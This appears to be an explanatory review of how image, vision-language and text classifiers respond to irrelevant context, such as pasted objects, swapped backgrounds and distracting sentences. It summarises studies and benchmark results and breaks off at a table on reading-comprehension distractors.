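# Robustness of Image and Text Classifiers to Irrelevant Context

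## What it means for a classifier to ignore a toaster beside a dog

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture one label from a fixed set, usually with a score for every label. Text classifiers do the same for sentences or documents, with labels such as "spam" or "positive review". A classifier is robust to irrelevant context if its label does not depend on parts of the input unrelated to what the label names.

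A classifier labels a photograph "dog". Someone then pastes a toaster onto the empty floor beside the dog, without changing any of the dog's pixels, and runs the classifier again. The label may stay "dog", become "toaster", or become something else. A *flip* is a change in the predicted label after a change to the input. *Context* is everything in the input other than the thing the label names, which here includes the floor, the wall and the toaster.

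The toaster beside a dog is an illustration that no published experiment seems to have used. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin kept parts of a zebra and replaced the rest of the photograph with other pictures, and they did much the same with a beagle in *Anchors* (2018). In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised the pixels of a sticker to make classifiers label any scene "toaster". On a table with a banana, the printed sticker changed one classifier's output from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into random ImageNet photographs, and it did rather poorly at producing that label. But their test counted only changes to "toaster", so this result does not show whether the classifiers kept the original labels.

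### The scores behind a label

A typical classifier first computes a raw score for each label, which can be any number. A function called softmax then raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the largest share, and people commonly read that share as the model's confidence.

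Suppose a classifier has only two labels, and the untouched photograph gets a raw score of 9 for "dog" and 4 for "toaster". Then

share of "dog" = e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁴) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 99.3%.

Now the toaster goes in. The raw score for "toaster" climbs to 8 while the one for "dog" stays at 9, which gives

share of "dog" = e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁸) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73.1%.

The label is still "dog", but the odds in its favour have dropped from about 148 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. A researcher who recorded only labels would report that the toaster had no effect. A small change can also flip the label. If the raw scores start at 5.1 for "dog" and 5.0 for "toaster", "dog" has a probability of 52.5%, and raising the "toaster" score by 0.2 flips the label while lowering that probability by only five points. A count of flipped labels therefore conflates the toaster's effect on the scores with how close the scores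 were before it was added.

Interpreting the 73.1% also requires the raw scores. In the example, the raw score for "dog" stayed at 9, and its share fell only because the toaster's score rose and softmax makes the shares sum to 1. The model had picked up a second object. The share would also have been 73.1% if the toaster's score had stayed at 4 and the dog's had dropped from 9 to 5, but in that case the toaster would have interfered with recognition of the dog.

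Real classifiers divide the total probability among many more labels, some of them close in meaning. In Seldon's *Anchor explanations for ImageNet*, a worked example from a software company's documentation, a photograph of a cat gets 82.1% for "tabby", 14.4% for "tiger cat" and 1.6% for "Egyptian cat". A flip from "tabby" to "tiger cat" would matter little to someone who wanted to know whether the picture showed a cat. A test will find more of these harmless flips as the label set becomes finer.

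### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A classifier can correctly label a dog beside a toaster for a bad reason. Perhaps nearly every dog in the training photographs stood on grass, and this one does too, so the classifier is relying on the grass to identify the dog.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define core features as visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with the object but are not part of it. A muzzle is a core feature for "dog". Their example of a spurious feature is fingers, for the label "band aid". They asked five crowd workers to classify each feature and used the majority answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious signal as one that predicts the output but has "no meaningful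 connection" to the process that produced the data. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand, when the model's task is to estimate the patient's age. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes expertise in the subject.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about choosing algorithms rather than labelling pictures, gives a more formal definition. It splits the input into two parts. The second part is spurious if it adds information about the right answer beyond what the first part provides during training, but adds none during deployment, when people use the model.

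These definitions can disagree. A collar helps to identify a dog that is half hidden behind a sofa, and dogs presumably wear collars about as often after deployment as in the training photographs. The collar would then be spurious under Singla and Feizi's definition, because it is not part of the dog, but not under the statistical definition, because it still helps to predict the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. For the dog and the toaster, it is enough to say that a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the label means.

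A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works only while that feature stays correlated with the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the arrangement changed, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. No test set with the original arrangement could have exposed this, since classifying by position and classifying by shape give the same answers there. Ordinary test sets have the same weakness because they usually come from the same pool of images as the training data.

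The pasted toaster is context, but it is probably not a spurious feature for "dog", because toasters do not often appear with dogs in photographs. It does contain the core features for the label "toaster". Pasting it in therefore mainly tests whether the classifier still predicts "dog" when the image also contains an object that fits another label. A classifier that relies entirely on grass to predict "dog" could pass, because the grass is still in the picture.

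### Three ways to change the picture

*Adding an object* introduces something new while leaving the dog and its surroundings unchanged. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of one photograph along their outlines and moved them step by step across another, to see how this affected the detection of the objects already there. But a pasted object has unnaturally sharp edges, and if it covers the dog's muzzle, it changes more than the context. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore reported separate results for positions where the new object covered nothing that the model had detected.

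The added content can also be a suspected spurious signal, such as the hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a signal by adding it to inputs that lack it and that the model does not already place in the class associated with the signal. The score is the share of those inputs that the model then places in that class. They call a model "spurious" if the score exceeds 0.85 and "normal" if it is below 0.1 for every signal and class they check. Only changes to the associated class count, so a model whose predictions change whenever anything is added does not score highly for that reason alone.

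*Exchanging the surroundings* keeps the dog and replaces the rest. A classifier that relies on grass to label the dog should fail this test. Geirhos and colleagues cite a cow that a network recognises on grassland and misses on a beach. A related test crops the surroundings away. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) cropped each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set to its largest annotated object and tested classifiers on the crops. The accuracy of EVA-02, the strongest model they tested on whole images, fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Lost context is probably part of the reason, but a tight crop also changes the object's size and framing, and the model had trained on full images.

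*Removing the object* means taking out the dog and leaving the lawn, so the classifier should no longer predict "dog". Geirhos and colleagues mention that a network may describe a green, hilly landscape as a herd of grazing sheep even when there are no animals in it.

Combining these tests is much more informative than using just one, because a single result can have several explanations. Suppose a classifier still outputs "dog" when someone adds a toaster beside a dog on a lawn, stops when they move the dog to a beach, and outputs "dog" again when they erase the dog from the lawn. The classifier is then relying mostly on the lawn, though the first result alone would have looked like robustness.

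### When a kept label is the right result

Whether stability is good depends on what changed. Assume that the original label was correct.

| | The label stays | The label flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant change** (a new rug under the dog) | Correct: the model is robust to this context | Error: the model is too sensitive |
| **Relevant change** (a cat in the dog's place) | Error: the model is not sensitive enough | Correct, provided the new label fits the new picture |

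*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the two errors as complementary: a classifier can be too sensitive to meaningless changes and not sensitive enough to meaningful ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that correcting the first error can worsen the second. The study used handwritten digits, where changing only 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5 for any human reader. One of the classifiers tested was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep the correct label under any alteration of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then made alterations within that limit that changed which digit people read. The classifier agreed with human readers on 60% of the examples an algorithm produced and 12% of those people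 made by hand. The guarantee still held, but it only ensured that the classifier's label would stay the same, which was the wrong behaviour for images whose digit had changed.

The result concerns small pixel changes, and pasting a toaster into an image is a larger change, so it applies here only by analogy. It is still a reason to be cautious about training a classifier to output "dog" regardless of what else is in the image, because the classifier might keep doing so when the dog is removed.

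Recent evidence for the bottom-left cell of the table comes from vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to pictures of mammals, including dogs, and asked how many legs each animal had. Five leading models of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered correctly 2.5% of the time on average, though they had made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures.

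*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with 554 pairs of pictures and 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people averaged 98.9% and 97.5%. In more than three quarters of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number for the object, so general trouble with counting explains little of the gap. They also overlooked a missing part far more often than an extra one. These results are for models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of the models raised their accuracy on edited pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

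An unchanged answer can hide a change in the model's intermediate layers, just as it can hide a change in the softmax shares. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, kept its original answer in 131 of 138 cases after an edit that changed the correct count. They also trained small auxiliary networks to read the count from the model's intermediate layers. In about half of the cases where the model gave the usual number, the readout from at least one layer gave the true count a probability above 50%.

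Testers of text models distinguish between the same two kinds of change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a testing method called CheckList. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises it, an invariance test applies changes that should not affect the label, and a directional expectation test applies changes that should shift it in a particular way. A model that gave every input the same label would pass all the invariance tests.

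### Pictures with two right answers

The table is based on the assumption that each picture has one correct label. This is questionable once a toaster is pasted in, because "toaster" is also an ImageNet label. A classifier that switches from "dog" to "toaster" still correctly names something in the picture, while one that switches to "cat" has made a mistake.

The problem also arises in ordinary photographs. Volkov and colleagues re-annotated ImageNet's validation images and found that 33.3% had more than one valid label. The single official label often reflected the search query used to find the picture, and frequently did not name the most prominent object. Brown and colleagues suggest that giving each image only one label rewards a network for finding the most salient item in the frame, which may be the toaster rather than the dog.

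Volkov and colleagues accept any valid label as correct, so a classifier that flips from "dog" to "toaster" is right both times and its accuracy does not change. The same flip is an error under the older rule, which accepts only "dog". A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also records which labels the classifier switched to. A flip to the pasted object may occur only because the classifier must give a single label, while a flip to something absent from the picture is better evidence that the context has disturbed recognition of the dog.

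An explanation method identifies what a prediction depended on, for instance by marking the influential pixels or by finding a part of the picture that is enough to keep the label. It could help here because comparing the labels before and after the toaster is pasted in can show whether the classifier still predicts "dog", but not whether that prediction depends on the muzzle or the lawn.

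## Image models when objects are added or backgrounds exchanged

In the published experiment closest to the toaster beside the dog, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant at many positions in a picture of a living room and recorded an object detector's output for each. Unlike a classifier, which gives one label, an object detector lists boxes around parts of the picture, each with a label and a confidence score, so it can report a dog and a toaster at once. If it stops detecting the dog or changes its label when a toaster is added, the need to choose a single label cannot be the reason.

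### Objects pasted into a scene

The photographs came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes that includes an outline for each labelled object. The researchers picked two photographs at random, copied the pixels inside one object's outline into the other photograph, and changed nothing else. They then shifted the object ten pixels at a time, which gave about a thousand test pictures for a typical photograph. They discarded objects too large to move far or too small to recognise without their surroundings. The detectors had been trained on COCO, so their training data included every kind of object that was pasted.

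In the living room, the detector failed to report the elephant at many positions and labelled it "chair" at one. At some positions, it also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and relabelled a chair as a couch. Elephants are rarely seen in living rooms, so the unusual combination may have caused these errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also copied objects to a new place within the same photograph. The detector still made errors, such as labelling a cow's foot "remote" when it was near a television.

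Striking pictures say little about how often this happens. To estimate a rate, the researchers took 29 photographs and moved an object across each in five-pixel steps. At every position they paired the boxes from the original photograph with boxes from the edited one, and allowed a pair only if both had the same label. The overlap of two boxes runs from 0, if they do not touch, to 1, if they coincide. The score for a position is

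S = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / (number of boxes before or after the edit, whichever is larger).

The count after the edit leaves out one box, so that detecting the pasted object does not lower the score. Suppose the detector found four objects in the original photograph, and afterwards finds three of them in exactly the same places, plus the elephant. Then S = 3/4 = 0.75. A position counts as disturbed if S falls below a chosen threshold, so this one would count at 0.95 but not at 0.5. (The caption of the results table describes the threshold a little differently, as the least overlap at which two boxes form a pair.)

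| Threshold | All positions | At most 20% of any original object covered | No original object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.7 | 31.3% | 8.2% | 4.95% |
| 0.95 | 53.7% | 22.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.99 | 75.6% | 51.3% | 22.4% |

The percentages are the share of positions where the pasted object disturbed the detection of other objects. Most of the disturbance comes from the pasted object covering other objects, since at a threshold of 0.5 the figure falls from 20.6% to 4.5% when it covers none of them. The toaster on an empty floor belongs in the right-hand column. At the strictest threshold, even a very slight movement of a box counts as a disturbance, so the 22.4% probably includes many changes that no user would notice.

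Even 4.5% is more than one might expect. Ordinary objects sometimes affect the rest of a detector's output, whereas Brown and colleagues had predicted that their toaster sticker would not, because they thought it worked by exploiting the rule that each image gets a single label. The evidence about ordinary objects comes from 29 photographs and detectors from 2018.

### How other pixels reach an object's label

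A small experiment with YOLOv3, a fast object detector, suggests that pixels that do not belong to an object can affect its label. YOLOv3 had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Rosenfeld and colleagues blacked out everything outside the cat's box, and the label stayed "zebra". They then blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat too, and the label became "cat". Finally, they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog".

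The second step shows that some of the non-cat pixels inside the box caused the "zebra" label. The last step shows that the area outside the box could also affect the label, depending on what filled it. This is more surprising, because blacking out that area had made no difference earlier. Finding no change after masking a region with one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence that the region does not matter.

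This happens because these detectors never compute a label from the object alone. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers called features. A cell's features depend on a patch of the picture, its receptive field, which can extend well beyond the object's box. YOLOv3 computes the label from a single cell. Other detectors combine the cells inside a rectangle, usually by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature. Suppose a feature that responds to stripes has the value 0.2 in the cells on the cat and 0.9 in one cell on a striped blanket beside it. Max-pooling passes 0.9 to the later layers without any indication that the stripes were outside the cat. Rectangles nearly always include some surroundings, and the receptive fields add more.

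Rosenfeld and colleagues call this feature interference and suggest it may be the root cause of most of their results, though one photograph is not enough to establish that. They list other possible causes, including the abrupt edges of pasted objects and a clean-up step in which the detector deletes boxes that overlap a stronger one. If the new object hides something the detector had strongly detected, a weaker box that used to be deleted can reappear, and neighbouring boxes may then change too. This usually happens only when something is hidden, so it explains the 4.5% less well than the 20.6%. The abrupt edges could explain both figures.

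### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a set of pictures for testing classifiers when the object stays the same and the background changes. It groups 370 of the 1,000 labels in standard ImageNet into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 450 test pictures. The set includes only photographs with exactly one annotated box, which keeps out most second objects.

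The researchers used an automatic tool called GrabCut to separate each object from its background, then pasted the objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of either the same class or a random class. To make background-only pictures, they removed the whole box around the object and filled the hole with repeated strips of the surrounding scene. They avoided software that generates a plausible filling because it might have learned to put an insect on a flower. A model trained only on cut-out objects still reached about 23% accuracy on background-only pictures, where random guessing gives 11%, so the size of the missing box apparently carries some information about the class.

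Backgrounds carry much more. Models that trained on nothing but backgrounds classified 40 to 50% of the original photographs correctly.

Ordinary models also use this information, but to very different degrees. The table gives the accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on pictures from the nine classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
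|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the gap between the two middle rows, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. The gap was 6 to 14 points across the models trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points across those trained on the nine classes. Comparing the random backgrounds with the original photographs instead would be misleading, because the first network loses almost 14 points even when its objects move to another background of the right class. Rough edges from the cutting probably cause part of that loss. Both middle rows have these edges, so their effect largely cancels out of the gap.

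The two networks perform almost identically on the original photographs (top row), although one gets more than twice as much out of the background as the other. The 17.8% may understate what the first network can do, because that network chooses among 1,000 labels, most of which lie outside the nine classes. The researchers examined whether its finer labels or larger training set explained its smaller gap, but neither accounted for much of it.

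An average over random backgrounds can hide very bad individual cases. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the model output the background's class. Unlike the gap of 6 to 14 points, this figure comes from searching for the worst background for each object, much as an attacker would. Some backgrounds misled the model on many objects. The most effective one from an insect picture made it classify 52% of the non-insect objects as "insect". In unedited photographs, the original background appeared to cause an error only about 3% of the time, counting errors that disappeared on a random background.

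The background helped far more often. A model trained on original ImageNet-9 photographs seemed to need it for about 35% of the test pictures, which it labelled correctly in full but incorrectly when the object was placed on a random background. That share is probably too high, because it includes failures caused by cutting out the objects, which makes them harder to recognise, as the second row of the table shows.

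Training on objects with random backgrounds removes most of the dependence on background but lowers accuracy on original photographs. With training sets of equal size, a model trained on original photographs scored 73.8% on objects with same-class backgrounds and 53.6% on objects with random ones, while a model trained on randomised pictures scored 71.3% and 71.5%. On original photographs, where the background is informative, the second model scored 73.2% and the first 86.0%. The second model scored lower because it made less use of the background, although some of the gap may again reflect the unnatural look of its training pictures.

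Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were also more accurate on every variant, including the background-only pictures, but accuracy rose faster on the pictures with exchanged backgrounds. The stronger models of 2020 were therefore better at using backgrounds and also less dependent on them.

### When "toaster" is an error

In ImageNet-9, switching to the background's class is always a mistake, because the picture contains no object of that class. If a toaster is pasted into a picture of a dog, however, the picture contains both objects. Whether changing the prediction from "dog" to "toaster" is an error then depends on what the single label is supposed to mean, and the way ImageNet was labeled leaves that unclear.

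*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet was labeled. The dataset's makers searched the web for each label and asked crowd workers to confirm that each picture contained an object of that kind, ignoring everything else. They never asked the workers to choose between labels, so a photograph of a dog with a toaster would have been labeled "dog" if a search for dogs had turned it up, and "toaster" if a search for toasters had.

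Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators to name every object in 10,000 ImageNet validation images and to pick out the main one. Of these images, 2,156 contained objects from several ImageNet classes. Every model they tested was at least 10 points less accurate on such images when scored against the official label. The difference nearly disappeared when they counted the label of any object in the image as correct.

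Newer models are also about as accurate on images with several valid labels as on images with one. Using their corrected labels, Volkov and colleagues measured EVA-02's accuracy at 91.5% on images with one valid label and 91.1% on images with several. GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, scored 77.9% and 77.2%. Images with more valid labels are easier to get right by chance, so similar accuracy does not prove that extra objects do no harm.

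Estimates of how common such images are vary widely. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had crowd workers check the roughly half of the validation set on which models disagreed with each other or with the official label. Around 29% of those images showed several objects or fell under labels that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) used the resulting labels and put the rate for the whole set at about 16%, compared with 48% for ImageNetV2, a later test set meant to match it. Volkov and colleagues' figure of a third comes from annotators who at first had to label every object they could find, so the estimates depend on the instructions as well as the images.

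When an image has two valid labels, a classifier often follows the dataset's labelling conventions rather than choosing the more prominent object. For 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators considered something other than the official label to be the main object, yet the models still gave the official label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. Tsipras and colleagues mention pictures of a soldier in a spiked helmet, where people name the uniform but the official label is "pickelhaube", the helmet. Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern for "desktop computer", where most pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one 29.9% of the time, but two strong models of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time. A change from one valid label to another can thus reflect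 a convention in the training data and be weak evidence of how well the model recognised either object.

For the dog and the toaster, the fairest standard is probably the one people apply to the same picture. Volkov and colleagues mark an object as dominant if a person notices it immediately, and they intend a single label to match a dominant object, though a picture can have several. If the toaster is as conspicuous as the dog, either label should count as correct. If the toaster is small and in the corner but the label still changes to "toaster", the classifier has made an error, even though the picture does contain a toaster. Some uses need a stricter standard. Software that searches a collection for pictures of dogs fails whenever it misses one, however conspicuous the toaster is.

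A model's second and third labels help to tell a harmless flip from a harmful one. Beyer and colleagues found that these labels were less accurate than the top label but far better than chance, although training had rewarded only one label per image. If "dog" slips to second place behind "toaster", the model has evidently still recognised the dog, but if it falls far down the list, the toaster has interfered with that recognition. It would also make sense to grade flips by severity, as *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) does for the mistakes that strong models still make on ImageNet.

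Brown and colleagues optimised the toaster sticker over many photographs, positions and sizes. In *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019), optimised stickers again outperformed ordinary pictures of the target object, this time for ten randomly chosen labels. A classifier's failure on the toaster sticker shows that someone can design pixels to defeat it, but is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real toaster on the floor.

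### Vision-language models and objects that do not fit the scene

A vision-language model can answer the question "Is there a dog in the image?", which avoids the problem of the single label. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) used such questions to test models on objects that do not fit their surroundings. They took 50 questions from the existing POPE benchmark, half with the answer "yes" and half "no", and changed only the object in each question, keeping the picture and the correct answer the same. For a picture of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, both of which were in the picture. For a country scene with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, neither of which was there.

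Li and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of questions with the true answer "yes" that it answers correctly. The researchers compute F1 for "yes" and for "no" and average the two, so coin-tossing scores about 50 and always answering "no" scores 33.3.

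| Model | 50 questions, fitting object | 50 questions, unfitting object | All of POPE | All of ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 100.0 | 60.8 | 88.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 88.7 | 76.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 | 74.8 |

The fall of about 40 points with the pictures unchanged is much larger than the gap between the full benchmarks, shown in the two right-hand columns. On the full ORIC benchmark, which has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, the same models score only 8 to 12 points below their results on POPE. The 50 original questions were easier than POPE as a whole, and their hand-picked replacements were harder than ORIC as a whole. With so few questions, a score near 60 also has a margin of error of more than ten points either way.

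Li and colleagues argue that low-level visual difficulty cannot explain the fall, since the pictures are identical. This claim is too strong because the object in question differs, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than the bat.

Scores varied widely among the remaining models. The benchmark covers 18 vision-language models and two detectors that accept any object name. The detectors scored about 72, and Emu3-Chat, a model without a separate image encoder, scored 64.8. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question and scored 33.3 on both benchmarks, so its score does not measure the effect of context. GPT-5 was the newest proprietary model tested and is more than a year old, so these scores may not hold for its successors.

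ORIC is designed to be hard. To find objects that are present but unexpected, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, but not the photograph, and asked whether a particular smaller object would also be there. They kept the objects for which it answered "no". To find absent objects that would be expected in a scene, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and kept the absent objects that scored highest for a similar photograph.

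They also measured the effect of this selection. With randomly chosen objects, GPT-5 answered 81.5% of the "yes" questions and 96.1% of the "no" questions correctly. Selecting unexpected objects lowered its accuracy on "yes" questions to 71.9%, and selecting plausible absent objects lowered its accuracy on "no" questions to 84.5%. GPT-5 helped choose the questions, which might have put it at a disadvantage, but accuracy fell by similar amounts for Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-9B.

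Object size is a more serious complication, since 45% of the objects in ORIC are small, compared with 28% in POPE. Li and colleagues report recall separately for small, medium and large objects, which allows a rough correction. Weighted by the mix of sizes in each benchmark, GPT-5's recall on "yes" questions is about 88% on POPE and 72% on ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, its recall would drop to about 85%. Size, as measured by these three broad categories, therefore explains about 3 points of the 16-point gap.

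Li and colleagues explain the rest as a conflict between evidence from the region that contains the object and evidence from the scene as a whole. When the region is unclear, the model relies on the scene, so it misses a train in an office or reports a ball on a baseball field that has none. If this is right, a scene that doesn't fit the object should lower recall most for small objects, which provide the least evidence. InternVL3-9B matches this prediction, with recall 19 points lower on ORIC than on POPE for small objects and 10 points lower for large ones. GPT-5 does not, since its recall is 10 points lower for both small and large objects and 17 points lower for medium-sized ones.

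The researchers also sorted the errors that persisted under four different wordings of the question. About half involved expectations from the scene as a whole, rather than from objects that usually appear together or from a nearly complete set with one piece missing. The researchers conclude that whole-scene expectations are the greatest difficulty. But they sorted a sample of about 300 ORIC questions in the same way, and about half of those were also of the whole-scene type, so the errors may just reflect the mix of questions.

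### Replacing the object or removing the scene

An experiment that varied the two sources of evidence separately gives stronger support to the idea that they compete. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used image-generating software to replace one object in each of 1,862 COCO photographs with others of similar real-world size. The replacements fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. For example, a large piece of ham might replace a laptop in an office. Six open models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, had to name the object in a marked region.

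On average, the models correctly named about 80% of the original objects, about 50% of the replacements that fitted the scene well and about 40% of those that fitted moderately or badly. As a control, the researchers also replaced some objects with newly generated ones of the same kind, such as a laptop with another laptop, and accuracy stayed at around 80%. The generating software therefore does not generally cause the drop. Most of the drop, from 80 to 50%, occurs when an object is replaced with a different kind that suits the scene, and poor fit accounts for only about 10 points more. The replacements may have been harder to name for other reasons, for instance because their names are less common.

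In the most informative part of the study, Merlo and colleagues added visual noise to either the object or the scene. Moderate noise on the object reduced accuracy to about 50% for original objects and to nearly zero for all replacements of a different kind. The models apparently named an object that would fit the scene, which was often correct when the object was the original. Noise on the scene raised accuracy for badly fitting objects, and the strongest noise raised it most. Moderate noise around the object also improved results for most other objects, so part of the benefit may come from making the marked region stand out.

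The researchers also examined attention in the smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. Attention weights determine how much each part of the picture contributes at a given layer. The model gave more weight to objects that did not fit the scene, even when it named them wrongly, so a failure to attend to the objects is unlikely to explain those errors. The pattern also appeared in VISIONS, a set of real photographs in which people had physically placed the odd objects, so the editing software did not create it.

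*Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tested how well two models identified objects in the full photograph and alone on a grey background. Removing the scene raised LLaVA 1.5-13B's accuracy from 62 to 71% but lowered InternVL3.5-14B's from 91 to 76%. The design may have inflated InternVL's accuracy with the full scene, because the models chose from eight names and the seven wrong ones were objects typical of other kinds of scene. In a kitchen, a model could have answered correctly by picking the only kitchen object on the list, without looking at the object itself.

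Vilas and colleagues also asked models which of eight scenes an object shown alone came from. LLaVA answered 58.6% of these questions correctly and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both scored about 85% when any scene in which the object occurs counted as correct. The models thus associate objects with particular surroundings. Pasting a toaster beside a dog may make a model more likely to treat the room as a kitchen, which could affect the other labels even where the toaster hides nothing.

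The best available comparison for a 2026 model comes from the cropping test by Volkov and colleagues. Gemma 4, an open vision-language model from Google, lost 5.6 points of accuracy on crops of the largest object compared with whole pictures, about half of EVA-02's loss. But Gemma 4 was much less accurate on whole pictures to begin with, and its 69.8% on the crops was still well below EVA-02's accuracy. The researchers also widened crops until they reached the next annotated object, so that each picture contained one labelled object with as much of its surroundings as possible. On these, the losses were closer, at 9.6 points for Gemma 4 and 13.6 for EVA-02. These wider crops include many smaller objects, so they do not isolate the effect of context either.

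## Text models when irrelevant words are added

Irrelevant context in text, like the toaster in an image, is a sentence, a link or a string of characters that someone adds without changing the right answer. For instance, a classifier that labels an airline passenger's tweet "negative" should still do so when a random web link follows the complaint.

### Why irrelevance is harder to guarantee in text

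Adding words to a sentence can change the meaning of the words already there, whereas pasting a toaster onto an empty patch of floor in a photo of a dog doesn't change the dog. Adding "not" to "the food is poor" turns it into mild praise, and "I thought the plane would be awful" reads as a complaint until "but it wasn't" follows it.

Unlike a tiny change to an image's pixels, a tiny change to a sentence often changes its meaning. Jia and Liang (2017) illustrate this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* with two sentences that share most of their words but state different facts. In one, Tesla moves to Chicago in 1880, and in the other, Tadakatsu moves there in 1881. They found that the models of the time tended to overlook such changes.

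Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to measure this weakness in commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and in the research models BERT and RoBERTa, which had been trained further on film reviews. On sentences such as "The food is not poor", which should count as positive or neutral, failure rates ranged from 2.6% for RoBERTa to 54.2% for Google's service. When the negation came at the end, as in the sentence about the plane, RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the time and the other four at least 84.8%.

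Someone therefore has to check that each added word is irrelevant. Explanation methods that replace words to see whether the label stays the same, including anchor explanations for text, have the same problem.

### Random links and distracting sentences

In one of the CheckList invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues added randomly generated links and Twitter handles to tweets about airlines. RoBERTa failed on 7.4% of them, Microsoft's service on 9.6%, BERT on 11.4%, Google's service on 13.4% and Amazon's on 24.8%. A prediction counted as a failure only if the label changed and the probability changed by more than 0.1, which excludes flips caused by small shifts between nearly tied labels. The commercial services were tested in November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar results.

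Jia and Liang used distractors that were much harder to ignore. They worked with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a span of text from the paragraph. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program replaced key words, changing "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It chose "Central Park" as a fake answer of a suitable type and produced a statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang then added each remaining sentence to the end of its paragraph.

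The study scored answers by F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| | Original paragraph | One approved sentence, chosen at random | The most damaging of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

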